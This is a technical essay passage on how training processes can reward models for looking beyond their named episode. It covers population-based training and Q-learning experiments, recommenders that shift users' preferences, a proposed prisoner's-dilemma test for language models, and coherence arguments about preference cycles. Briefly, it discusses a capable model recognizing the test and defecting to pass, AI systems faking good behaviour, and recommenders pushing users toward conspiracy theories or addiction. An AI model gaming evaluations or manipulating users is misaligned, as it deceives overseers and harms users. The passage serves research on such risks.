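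## When training looks further than the named episode

MONA works only if training ignores what happens after each one-step episode. Cutting the recorded data into short pieces doesn't guarantee this, because some training processes respond to losses in later episodes even though nobody designed them to. Designers need to recognize these processes whether they want short-sighted agents or want training to account for later losses, for example to discourage pressing the button.

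### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is the unit that designers choose to call an episode, usually because it seems natural and a reward comes at its end, like a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span over which training punishes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens in August can affect an update, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and can be far shorter.

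The named episode and the incentivized episode often coincide, since designers tend to end an episode where the environment resets. They differ if someone calls each next-token prediction an episode, because pretraining also shapes a model's computations at one token to help its later predictions. This can make the next prediction slightly worse if later ones improve by more. The incentivized episode runs to the end of the text for these internal computations, but lasts only one token for the predictions themselves, because they can't change the text. One training process can therefore have incentivized episodes of different lengths for different parts of a model's behaviour.

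In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. An ordinary training rule updates them along the way, and the developers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. Even if the training rule treats each game as an episode, an agent that loses some early games in a way that helps it win the last one is more likely to be kept. A selection process around training that judges results over many updates is called an outer loop, and here it spans all 100 games. Carlsmith expects that outer loops may influence agents much less than gradient updates do, and in this example the selection happens only once.

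### Does the definition hold up?

A commenter on Carlsmith's text calls the incentivized episode a confused concept. Carlsmith defines it as a span beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences, but the commenter replies that no definition can guarantee this. A designer could use ten-minute episodes and reward any sign that the model cares about the next century, perhaps by inspecting its internal computations. Training would then push the model to care about events long after the episode, even though every reward came within it. The commenter prefers the name "incentivizing episode", because we know which events cause the updates but not which goals the updates will produce.

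A footnote in Carlsmith's report strengthens this objection. If a person perfectly predicts how many gold coins an action will eventually yield and immediately rewards the action on that basis, the updates are the same as if training had waited and counted the coins. But Carlsmith's incentivized episode includes only consequences that have already happened when the update comes. Two training processes with identical updates would then have incentivized episodes of different lengths, so we can't infer from the length how far ahead training pushes a model to look.

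The reader is right about goals, and Carlsmith partly agrees, accepting that a long-term goal may earn more reward within an episode than a short-term one. For losses that cross an episode boundary, though, a narrower version of the concept is enough. A loss that nobody predicts and that occurs in a later episode can change the parameters only if some causal process connects it to them. A small experiment can show whether such a process exists.

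### A test for short-sightedness

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues published an experiment in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −0.5. Switching to defection earns 0.5 once, and switching to cooperation earns −1 once. They set $\gamma = 0$ to check whether supposedly short-sighted training really is short-sighted. If it is, the agent should defect, so training fails the test if the agent mostly cooperates.

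Each agent's policy was a single number, initialized at random, that set its probability of defecting. Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost never cooperated, so they passed the test.

### Copying the best agents

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps (the interval), it ranks the agents by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts every agent's learning rate.

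The agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short. Larger populations helped because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Cooperation appeared even at an interval of one step, when the ranking used a single reward. The ranking couldn't have added up rewards over time, so the explanation must be a correlation between an agent's current and previous behavior. An agent that cooperates with probability $q$ now probably cooperated with about the same probability a step ago, since its parameters have barely changed. Its expected reward is therefore close to its long-run average of $0.5q - 0.5$, which rises with $q$. The ranking favors cooperators because their earlier cooperation gave them better starting states, even though an update, which compares an agent's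 two possible actions from the same state, favors defecting.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, until agent 1 switches to defecting. They follow the first two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. Continuing by hand under the same rules, without any gradient updates, gives a different ending:

| Step | Defectors | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 | Replacement |
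|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 copied over 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 copied over 1, which still defects |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | A cooperator copied over 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | A cooperator copied over 1, no change |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | A cooperator copied over 2 |
| 6 | None | 0 | −1 | A cooperator copied over 2, no change |

The other three agents get 0 throughout. Defection spreads for one step, because a new defector benefits from a cooperative past, and then disappears. A single cooperator among five defectors gets −1 at its first step while the others get −0.5, so it is replaced at once. Selecting at every step can therefore preserve cooperation but not start it, so the random starting policies are important. If selection happened every two steps, a lone cooperator would have time to reach a reward of 0 and would then spread.

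To separate the effect of this correlation from the effect of a longer time span, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second, outer REINFORCE loop that adjusted the parameters to increase the sum of the last $T$ rewards. It produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. If we treat the $T$ steps as one episode, each cooperative action subtracts 0.5 from the sum, and all but the last also add 1 within the episode. The slope of the sum in $q$ is therefore $T/2 - 1$, which is −0.5 for $T = 1$, 0 for $T = 2$ and 4 for $T = 10$.

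The outer loop also changed the result of the supervised test with two random numbers. Raising one prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error but removes all the variance of the other number at the next step. This lowers the total error if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent never learned to do this, but population-based training often did when the population was large.

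### Q-learning and stale estimates

Q-learning can fail the test without any outer loop. With $\gamma = 0$, its estimate for each action is an average of the rewards that followed that action. The agent can't see its previous action, so it keeps only two estimates. Krueger and colleagues had it choose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and act at random otherwise.

In 3 of the first 5 runs shown, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, and 10 of all 30 runs ended this way. The behaviour persisted in runs extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, it depended on a special starting point, in which the agent had one invented memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −0.5 and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

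The reported estimates are consistent with each other. In the cooperating runs, the estimates for cooperating and defecting were both about −0.07. If two averages are equal, each equals the overall average reward, which is $0.5f - 0.5$ when the agent cooperates in a share $f$ of all steps. Setting this to −0.07 gives $f = 0.86$. In 100 such steps, the agent cooperates 86 times, 6 of them just after a defection, for an average of $-6/86 \approx -0.07$. It defects 14 times, 6 of them just after cooperating and 8 just after defecting, for an average of $(3 - 4)/14 \approx -0.07$.

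The two estimates stay close because the agent updates only the estimate for the action it takes. Suppose that after those 100 steps the agent happens to defect at random:

| Step | Action | Reward | Estimate for defecting | Estimate for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | | | −0.071 | −0.070 |
| 101 | Defect, at random | 0.5 | −0.033 | −0.070 |
| 102 | Defect | −0.5 | −0.063 | −0.070 |
| 103 | Defect | −0.5 | −0.088 | −0.070 |
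| 104 | Cooperate | −1 | −0.088 | −0.080 |
| 105 | Cooperate | 0 | −0.088 | −0.080 |

The first defection is rewarded, so the agent defects again. Each defection that follows another earns −0.5, so the estimate for defecting falls quickly, while the estimate for cooperating is not updated and still reflects the agent's cooperative past. After three defections, the estimate for cooperating is higher, and the agent goes back to cooperating. It then cooperates until the next random defection, about 20 steps later on average. With three defections in about every 22 steps, the agent again cooperates about 86% of the time.

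A general formula explains why some runs end in cooperation and others don't. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent defected at the previous step given that it defects now, minus the same probability given that it cooperates now. The estimates then differ, on average, by

$$Q(\text{defect}) - Q(\text{cooperate}) = 0.5 - \rho.$$

If the current action carries no information about the previous one, $\rho = 0$ and defecting looks better by 0.5. In the cooperating runs, the agent defected just before 8 of its 14 defections and just before 6 of its 86 cooperative steps, so $\rho = 0.57 - 0.07 = 0.5$ and defecting no longer looks better. An agent that settles into always defecting, except when it explores at random, has $\rho$ near 0 because its rare cooperative steps come at random times. In those runs, Krueger and colleagues report estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating,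 a gap of 0.47.

REINFORCE doesn't have this weakness, because the effect of the previous action on its expected update averages out to zero.

### Moving the agents around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are agents and move every agent to the next copy after each step. When an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever agent arrives after it.

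Suppose two agents cooperate with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In their own environments, the formula $0.5q - 0.5$ gives them expected rewards of −0.05 and −0.45, so a ranking favours the cooperator. If they trade places at every step, each inherits the other's past:

| Agent's probability of cooperating | Expected reward, own environment | Expected reward, swapped environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.05 | $0.1 - 0.45 - 0.5 = -0.85$ |
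| 0.1 | −0.45 | $0.9 - 0.05 - 0.5 = 0.35$ |

Once agents are swapped between environments, the ranking favours the defector. In both simple tests, swapping reduced the far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level of training without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short selection intervals. With 10 agents and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Swapping also fixed the problem in Q-learning in every run, because an agent's action no longer predicts the state of the environment it enters.

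### A model of a news site

The remedy failed in a third environment, a simulated news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network recommends an article, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article to a type of user raises that type's interest in similar articles. It also makes that type more or less likely to return, depending on how interesting the article was. The network's only task is to predict the click.

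Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up almost the whole audience.

Population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did when the recommenders were above about 60% accuracy, and less when they were below it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the effect. They built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, which they call extremely crude, so the results show that an outer loop can speed up such changes but not by how much on a real site.

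Context swapping didn't significantly reduce the changes here, and without an outer loop it mainly slowed learning. This is probably because swapping needs interchangeable environments. In the prisoner's dilemma, every copy of the environment is in one of two states, and defecting earns 0.5 more in both. On the news site, each copy develops its own audience, so a recommender that moves to another copy finds users whose tastes it hasn't learned.

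### Retraining on users who remember

A real recommender's users persist from one round of training to the next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems that can change what their users want. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one, and the reward is −100. After that he is a conspiracy theorist, and the reward for each further theory is 100. The total reward from influencing Bob is therefore −100 over one visit, zero over two, and positive over three or more.

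A system trained only on immediate reward does not convert the original Bob. But if Bob comes to believe in conspiracies some other way, it keeps showing him theories, because each one now earns an immediate reward of 100, and without them he would lose interest. If the operator retrains on current clicks every week, the share of conspiracy theorists among its users can therefore grow without the system ever converting anyone, and each round of training adapts to that audience. Training still gives no credit for the growth. The system moves toward a stable point, like the bank that retrains on its own borrowers.

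This changes if the operator also compares versions on a long-term metric. Suppose one version, because of its random seed, sometimes shows conspiracy theories to new users. Over 10 visits, a converted user brings in $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$. An operator who keeps the version with the highest engagement per quarter would choose this one, even though every training update to both versions used a single-visit horizon. Retraining supplies new versions, and the comparison acts as an outer loop that selects among them.

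How the operator assigns users to versions then matters. If each user stays with one version for the whole quarter, each version faces the audience it has shaped, like an agent in its own environment. If a random version serves each visit, one version's effects spill over to the others, as in context swapping, and the operator can no longer tell which version caused a long-term effect.

Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. They also argue that a shorter horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait can be the best choice for a system that counts only the next click and ignores the user's later loss of trust, and they cite YouTube's use of longer horizons to reduce it. But longer horizons may make it worthwhile to encourage addiction. In one case they construct, influencing the user is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An operator who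 doesn't know the horizon training actually uses can't say which of these effects to expect.

Fresh feedback doesn't necessarily undo the influence either. If the operator relearns users' preferences from time to time, users whose preferences the system has already changed may ask for more of the same.

### How much weight the next episode gets

These mechanisms are easier to compare by the weight $w$ each gives to an action's effect on the next episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next episode, so training favours cooperating if $w > 0.5$. With the button, pressing raises reward by 1 now and lowers it by 10 in the next episode, so training favours refraining if $w > 0.1$.

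| Training process | Weight $w$ on the next episode | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with $\gamma = 0$ | 0 | Defection |
| Retraining on fresh data, without comparing versions | 0 | Not tested; the formula predicts defection |
| Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$, previous action hidden | $\rho$, which depends on the agent's habits | Cooperation in 10 of 30 runs |
| Copying the best agents, each in its own environment | 1 | Often cooperation |
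| Copying the best agents, with context swapping | 0 | Mostly defection |
| Outer REINFORCE over $T$ steps | $(T-1)/T$ | Cooperation only if $T > 1$ |

Every row depends on some state persisting from one episode to the next. If the environment resets completely, an action has no effect on the next episode, so the weight makes no difference. Persisting state is easy to overlook when it is in the training process. *Non-myopia stories*, an online essay on why short-sighted training might produce far-sighted models, mentions a language model whose performance decides which documents it trains on next. Such a model could do better overall if doing badly at first got it easier documents.

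The weight gives the direction of an outer loop's push but not its strength, which depends on how often the outer loop selects compared with how often the inner rule updates. The essay's main example is a group of 100 stamp-collecting agents. The inner rule updates each agent every 10 days, and every 50 days the outer loop copies the 50 best agents over the 50 worst. Suppose one agent gives up some stamps today to get more later, and agents like it always rank in the top half. Their number can double at each selection, so they need seven selections, or 350 days, to take over. In that time, each agent goes through 35 gradient updates that push against the habit. When selection follows every step, as in some of the runs by Krueger and colleagues, the number of agents with a rare habit can double with each update.

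*Non-myopia stories* also treats engineers as an outer loop, since they try different settings and keep the ones that work best. The essay leaves open whether this selects strongly enough to matter. Carlsmith thinks such pressures are weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely AI systems are to fake good behaviour. The arithmetic mostly supports him. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates once is equivalent to halving the pool about ten times, and few projects train that many large models. But this estimate assumes that engineers compare whole models. A company that runs frequent automated comparisons of small variants would select far more often.

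### The test applied to language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments, suggests running the prisoner's dilemma on language models. (HI-ADS stands for "hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift", the 2020 paper's name for the problem.) A consequence-blind model ignores the effects of its choices, and pretraining on existing text seems likely to produce one. The test would look for models that do take those effects into account. The proposal reports no results.

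The test is hard to apply to a finished language model, mainly because it was designed for learning algorithms and a finished model has no reward to pursue until someone gives it one. A researcher could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. A model may also cooperate because it is imitating the many people who have written about cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas. One commenter considers this close to fatal, since nobody can reliably separate a model's own behaviour from that of a character it is imitating. Another suggests moving the test far from the training data, for instance by using an invented language.

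The proposal's preferred test is to fine-tune the model on the game with $\gamma = 0$ and see whether it still cooperates. According to the proposal, cooperation after this training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and the model should not be deployed until someone has investigated. However, a capable model might recognize the test, especially if the 2020 paper is in its training data, and defect to pass. The proposal therefore suggests testing models early, before they can recognize the test, and using more complex environments that are harder to identify.

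Slow learning could also produce a false alarm. The average REINFORCE update lowers the probability of cooperating, but its size is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is tiny when $q$ is close to 1. With a single parameter, as in the key task, and a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts at $q = 0.5$ needs about 270 updates to reach 0.1, while one that starts at $q = 0.999$ needs about 20,000 just to reach 0.5. So a language model that learned from human text to cooperate almost every time could keep cooperating through a short fine-tuning run without optimizing for future reward. A model that deliberately avoided defecting would look the same, because training can't reinforce an action the model never tries. A researcher could tell these cases apart by forcing the model to defect in some training episodes and checking whether it then learns at the expected rate.

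## Whether inconsistent choices spread over episodes can be penalized

In the button and prisoner's dilemma examples, the later loss lowers the reward of some later episode, so an outer loop can respond to it. But choices in separate episodes can be inconsistent, meaning that no single ranking of the outcomes could produce them, without lowering the reward of any episode. For example, an agent could choose A over B in one episode, B over C in another and C over A in a third, and each choice could look sensible by itself. There is a short argument that ordinary training can't penalize such an agent. Its premises mostly hold for standard training, but its conclusion is easy to overstate, because training corrects many inconsistent choices without detecting the inconsistency.

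### The argument

Suppose every episode consists of one choice between two contracts, after which the environment resets. There are three kinds of episode, all equally common: the agent chooses between A and B, between B and C, or between C and A. The argument has three premises:

- The objective is a sum over episodes, and each term depends only on what happens in that episode.
- The policy can choose separately in each kind of episode, so changing one choice leaves the others alone.
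- Consistency is a property of the choices taken together, since no single choice can be inconsistent.

It follows that no term of the objective measures consistency. To see this in symbols, let $x$ be 1 if the agent takes A over B, $y$ be 1 if it takes B over C, and $z$ be 1 if it takes C over A, and let each be 0 otherwise. The choices form a cycle when $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all 1 or all 0. A penalty of 1 for cycles would have to equal

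$$1 - x - y - z + xy + yz + zx,$$

which is 1 for the two cycles and 0 for the other six combinations. The products make the cost of one choice depend on the others. The episodic objective has the form $f(x) + g(y) + h(z)$, which contains no products.

A simple count also shows that episodic rewards can favour particular consistent policies but not consistent policies as a group. One cycle takes A, B and C, and the other takes the options that the first one leaves. Together they take every option once, so their average reward is half the sum of the six rewards on offer. The average over all eight policies is the same, so the average over the six consistent ones is too.

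### One agent, three sets of rewards

Suppose an agent picks A, B and C in the three kinds of episode. The table shows how much each choice gains or loses compared with the alternative, under three different rewards.

| Rewards | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Equal: 2 for every contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set by the pair: 1 for A against B, B against C, and C against A, otherwise 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |

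With the fixed rewards, taking C earns 2 less than taking A. Suppose this choice has its own parameter, as the purchase did in the key task, and the agent starts by taking C with probability 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the average REINFORCE update lowers this probability to 0.1 after about 130 episodes of this kind. The agent then takes A, B and A, which fits the ranking $A \succ B \succ C$. This happens without a trader exploiting the agent and without any comparison between kinds of episode in the update.

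The same thing happens with any fixed rewards that aren't all equal. The gains around the cycle sum to zero, as the single overseer's approvals did, so at least one gain is negative, and training discourages the choice that produces it.

Training still penalizes departures from the designer's values, not inconsistency itself. A cycle is penalized because it must contain at least one such departure. Over the three kinds of episode, the cycle earns 6 and the best ranking earns 8, but the reverse ranking, $C \succ B \succ A$, earns only 4 even though it is consistent.

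With equal rewards, all eight policies earn 6 and the average update is zero. If the three probabilities start at 0.5 and each independently drifts by chance to 0 or 1, the agent ends up with cyclic choices one time in four.

When the reward depends on the pair, the cycle earns 3 and no consistent ranking earns more than 2, so training teaches the cycle. Such rewards can come from voters who each have a consistent ranking, as with the panel that approved every swap. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses such a majority cycle to prove that no reward model, meaning a function that gives each response a score, can represent cyclic preferences. A reward model fitted to the panel's votes must contradict at least one majority, and training on its scores would be like training on fixed rewards.

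That protection holds only if a contract's score is the same in every question. Reward models for language models read the prompt as well as the response. "A or B?" and "C or A?" are different prompts, so a reward model could score A at 1 in one and 0 in the other.

### A fee that training may not read

Now suppose the agent starts each episode holding one contract and pays 0.5 to swap it for another. In each episode, it swaps B for A, C for B, or A for C.

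If the fee counts in the episode's reward, every gain in the table falls by 0.5. With fixed or equal rewards, the gains then add up to −1.5, so at least one swap loses 0.5 or more. A scored fee therefore breaks the ties that let the cycle persist, but it doesn't give the agent a ranking. With equal rewards, training teaches the agent to keep whatever it holds, so it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Without fees these choices would form the opposite cycle, but this agent never pays, so nobody can exploit it. With pair-dependent rewards, each swap still gains 0.5, and training teaches the agent to keep paying.

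If the fee comes out of an account that isn't used in training, the table doesn't change. The agent's losses then depend on the rewards it was trained on. An agent trained on the fixed rewards refuses to trade A for C, so if it keeps its contracts from one occasion to the next after training, a trader can collect at most two fees from it, one for moving it from C to B and one for B to A. An agent trained on equal rewards may still have cyclic preferences, and then it pays 1.5 per cycle for as long as the offers continue.

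### Objections to the premises

The objective of standard training is a sum over episodes. A designer can change this, for instance with DReST, which lowers the reward for repeating choices from earlier episodes. Outer loops also evaluate results over many episodes. But if the environment resets, an outer loop that adds up rewards over 1,000 episodes ranks policies in the same order as the sums above, so it doesn't penalize a cycle among equal rewards either. It would do so only if the agent's contracts carried over between episodes and the fees counted.

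The premise that the policy can choose separately in each kind of episode is much weaker. It holds for a table with one entry per situation but usually fails for a neural network, which uses the same parameters everywhere. Suppose the agent gives each contract one score and takes A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}},$$

and likewise for the other pairs. This agent can't usually take A over B, B over C and C over A, because no scores fit a cycle. Even rewards that favour the cycle can't teach it. Its expected total stays below 2 out of a possible 3, and it gets close to 2 only by adopting a consistent ranking such as $A \succ B \succ C$. The agent is consistent without any penalty for inconsistency, because its parameters can't express anything else.

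Sharing parameters can also prevent training from correcting a cycle. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of taking whichever option the prompt lists first. If the prompts read "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A", an agent with $p$ near 1 takes A, B and C. Under the fixed rewards, the three kinds of episode push the parameter by $+1$, $+1$ and $-2$ times $p(1-p)$, so the average update is zero even though the agent earns 6 across the three prompts and could earn 8. With separate parameters, training would have corrected the mistake. A real network can learn both a habit about position and something about the contracts, so which of these effects is stronger is an empirical question.

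The premise that consistency is a property of the choices taken together assumes that we know when two outcomes are the same. In his 2019 essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo discusses a traveller who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 to go on to Berkeley, and 50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted 150 dollars if outcomes are places, but may simply like round trips if outcomes are whole histories. Ngo argues that no theorem requires preferences to be about momentary states, and that many ordinary goals, such as playing a song from beginning to end, are not. He also observes that nobody returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller is at least a little older. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he kept the main point.

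In training, the reward determines whether A counts as the same outcome whichever contract the agent turned down. If each contract has a fixed reward, A is the same outcome in every case. If the reward depends on the pair offered, "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" are different outcomes, so choosing A over B, B over C and C over A does not by itself conflict with the rewards.

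### Invisible in principle

The strongest argument that the limit is one of principle comes from comparing two agents. One takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. The other picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random before each episode and follows it, so it also makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. The two agents produce the same choices and rewards with the same frequencies, so no quantity that training computes from these episodes can distinguish them on average, however many episodes there are.

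At more extreme frequencies, an observer could tell that the agent's choices did not come from a random mixture of rankings. Any single ranking produces either one or two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if an agent draws its rankings at random, the probabilities of these three choices must add up to between 1 and 2. An agent that makes each choice with probability 0.9 has a total of 2.7, which is too high. But an observer would have to compare results from all three kinds of episode to find this out. REINFORCE adds up the updates from all three kinds but does not make that comparison.

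Some losses also depend on decisions in different episodes taken together. Suppose an assistant reviews two equivalent loan applications, worded differently, in separate episodes. Both are borderline, so accepting and rejecting earn the same reward. If the assistant accepts one and rejects the other, the bank faces a complaint that costs it 10. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two decisions, with 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. The loss is then $10(x + y - 2xy)$. Because of the product $xy$, this loss can't be written as a sum of separate rewards for each decision. By contrast, the agent pays a swap fee at a particular moment, so the designer can score it then.

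### Invisible in practice

The opposing view is that a consistency penalty would add very little. If the designer has consistent values and scores every choice by them, any cycle among outcomes of different value contains a choice that loses reward, while a cycle among outcomes of equal value loses nothing by those values. On this view, the inconsistencies that remain after training come from ordinary gaps in the rewards or the data, which a designer could close.

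Ties are one such gap. Training doesn't correct a choice between options with equal rewards, and it corrects the choice only slowly when the rewards are nearly equal. If the rewards are 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00 instead of 3, 2 and 1, taking C over A loses 0.02, and the average update takes about 13,000 episodes instead of 130 to lower the probability of C from 0.9 to 0.1. If each reward also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 20,000 samples of each option before the difference is twice its standard error. Training that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one creates ties among all correct answers.

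Training may also never offer some of the choices. If it offers only "A or B" and "B or C", an agent with separate parameters for each pair learns to choose A over B and B over C, but its choice between A and C stays as it was before training. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so no designer is likely to cover them all. An agent with one score per outcome needs to train on far fewer pairs, since learning $u_A > u_B$ and $u_B > u_C$ also settles the choice between A and C.

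Rewards can also change during training. Suppose the agent first learns to take A over B and B over C under the rewards 3, 2 and 1. The designer then changes the rewards to 1 for A and 3 for C and offers only "C or A" from then on, so the agent learns to take C. Each choice earned the higher reward when the agent learned it, but together the three choices form a cycle.

The practical reading explains preference cycles better. Given fixed rewards, separate parameters and enough exploration, training removes every cycle that lowers reward. But the practical reading doesn't cover the loan applications, where the options in each decision earn equal reward and the loss comes from the combination. Changing the reward for either decision alone wouldn't prevent that loss, so the designer would need a score that depends on both decisions.

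### Who bears the total loss

Coherence arguments, which hold that advanced AI systems will become consistent, usually rest on the idea that an inconsistent agent loses something it cares about, and they assume that somebody notices the total loss.

John Wentworth's essay *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result of this type without traders or money pumps. An agent moves through a series of states, and its current state and action fully determine the next state. Only the state at the final time has value, and the earlier steps give no reward. The best value the agent can reach from state $s$ at time $t$ is then

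$$V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s', t+1),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states it can reach next. Suppose that A and B are both reachable from two different states, and the agent goes to A from one of them and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the move to A shows that $V(A,t) \ge V(B,t)$, and the move to B shows the reverse, so the two are equal. The final states that the agent reaches from A and from B must then have equal value too.

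Each inconsistency of this sort adds one equation between final states. If the equations link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every outcome is equally good, and then every policy is optimal. The simplest example is an agent that could go anywhere but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal in every state only if all states are equally good.

The three-choice example contains a one-step version of this reasoning. Picking A, B and C is optimal under fixed rewards only if $w_A \ge w_B \ge w_C \ge w_A$, which makes all three equal. Wentworth adds that the result extends to approximately optimal agents. In the example, an agent whose every choice comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best available reward can choose in a cycle only if the three rewards lie within $2\varepsilon$ of one another.

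Wentworth stresses that the theorem depends on earlier steps giving no reward. If the designer can choose any reward for every step, then any policy is optimal for some nontrivial rewards, because the designer can reward whatever the policy does. He concludes that an inconsistent agent can count as a maximizer only if myopic objectives dominate its behaviour. Training across many episodes resembles this exception, since each episode has its own reward and those rewards need not be consistent with one another. The theorem applies much better within a long episode with one reward at the end. Training on such episodes discourages contradictory steps, and shared parameters could carry the resulting habits into other episodes.

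A reader commenting on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asks why we should expect training to produce an agent from the restricted set that the theorem describes. The theorem shows what an optimal policy for final outcomes would look like, but not that training finds one.

Elliott Thornley's essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems* disputes a stronger claim, that theorems prove an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility. A dominated strategy is one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In the best known of the theorems usually cited, von Neumann and Morgenstern prove that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including transitivity. That theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions. A commenter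 replied that theorems relevant to coherence plainly exist even if their assumptions are open to dispute, and that by the same reasoning one could deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting.

Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. A trader could offer this person the album for the egg plus a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, leaving them a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes that an agent never settle for an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule prevents the loss without changing any preference, but it requires a record of what the agent turned down. An agent that begins each episode without memory of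 the last can't follow the rule across episodes, and ordinary training won't teach it to, because neither trade is a loss within its own episode.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) answers another objection, which Grace attributes to Rohin Shah. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the coherence arguments seem to predict nothing. A creature that twitches on the ground, for example, may value exactly those twitches. Grace replies that a creature's actual preferences matter as well as its outward behaviour. If those preferences conflict, something may push the creature to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. She suggests that the agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may favour consistency, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

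Each of these requires something to respond to the total loss. To reform itself, the agent has to notice that it has taken a loss for no gain, which is hard if it remembers only the current episode. Competition between agents works like an outer loop, and it penalizes the losses only if they affect which agents win. The process that produces the agent is training, and an update computed from one episode at a time doesn't respond to a loss that appears only in the total across episodes.

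In an example from Grace that matches the case of shifting rewards, an agent values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. The agent has no internal conflict, so it has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to trade 13 blue balls for a red one, and the agent then trades 15 for one because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. The owner then has a reason to retrain the agent, provided the owner compares Tuesday's trades with the rest of the week's. Grace describes the pressure towards consistency as real but of unknown strength, and points out that it has not made humans consistent.

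### How consistent language models are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found few preference cycles in the largest language models, although we might expect many if training across separate episodes can't penalize cycles as such. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. Each question was a separate conversation, and so a separate episode.

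They put each pair to the model in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of preferring one outcome to the other. To these they fitted a model in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts most of the choices, the preferences are close to a single ranking. The fit improved as models became larger. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas independent coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations, with greater accuracy in larger models, which fits the idea of a shared score for each outcome.

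The result is good evidence that consistency across episodes can appear without a term that rewards it, but it doesn't show where the consistency comes from. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble one another because their pretraining data overlaps. The models also differ in their later training, and nobody varied the training in these experiments to see which part mattered.

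The low rate of cycles may also be partly due to how researchers combine answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations represented seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity and both presentation orders, and the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output token.

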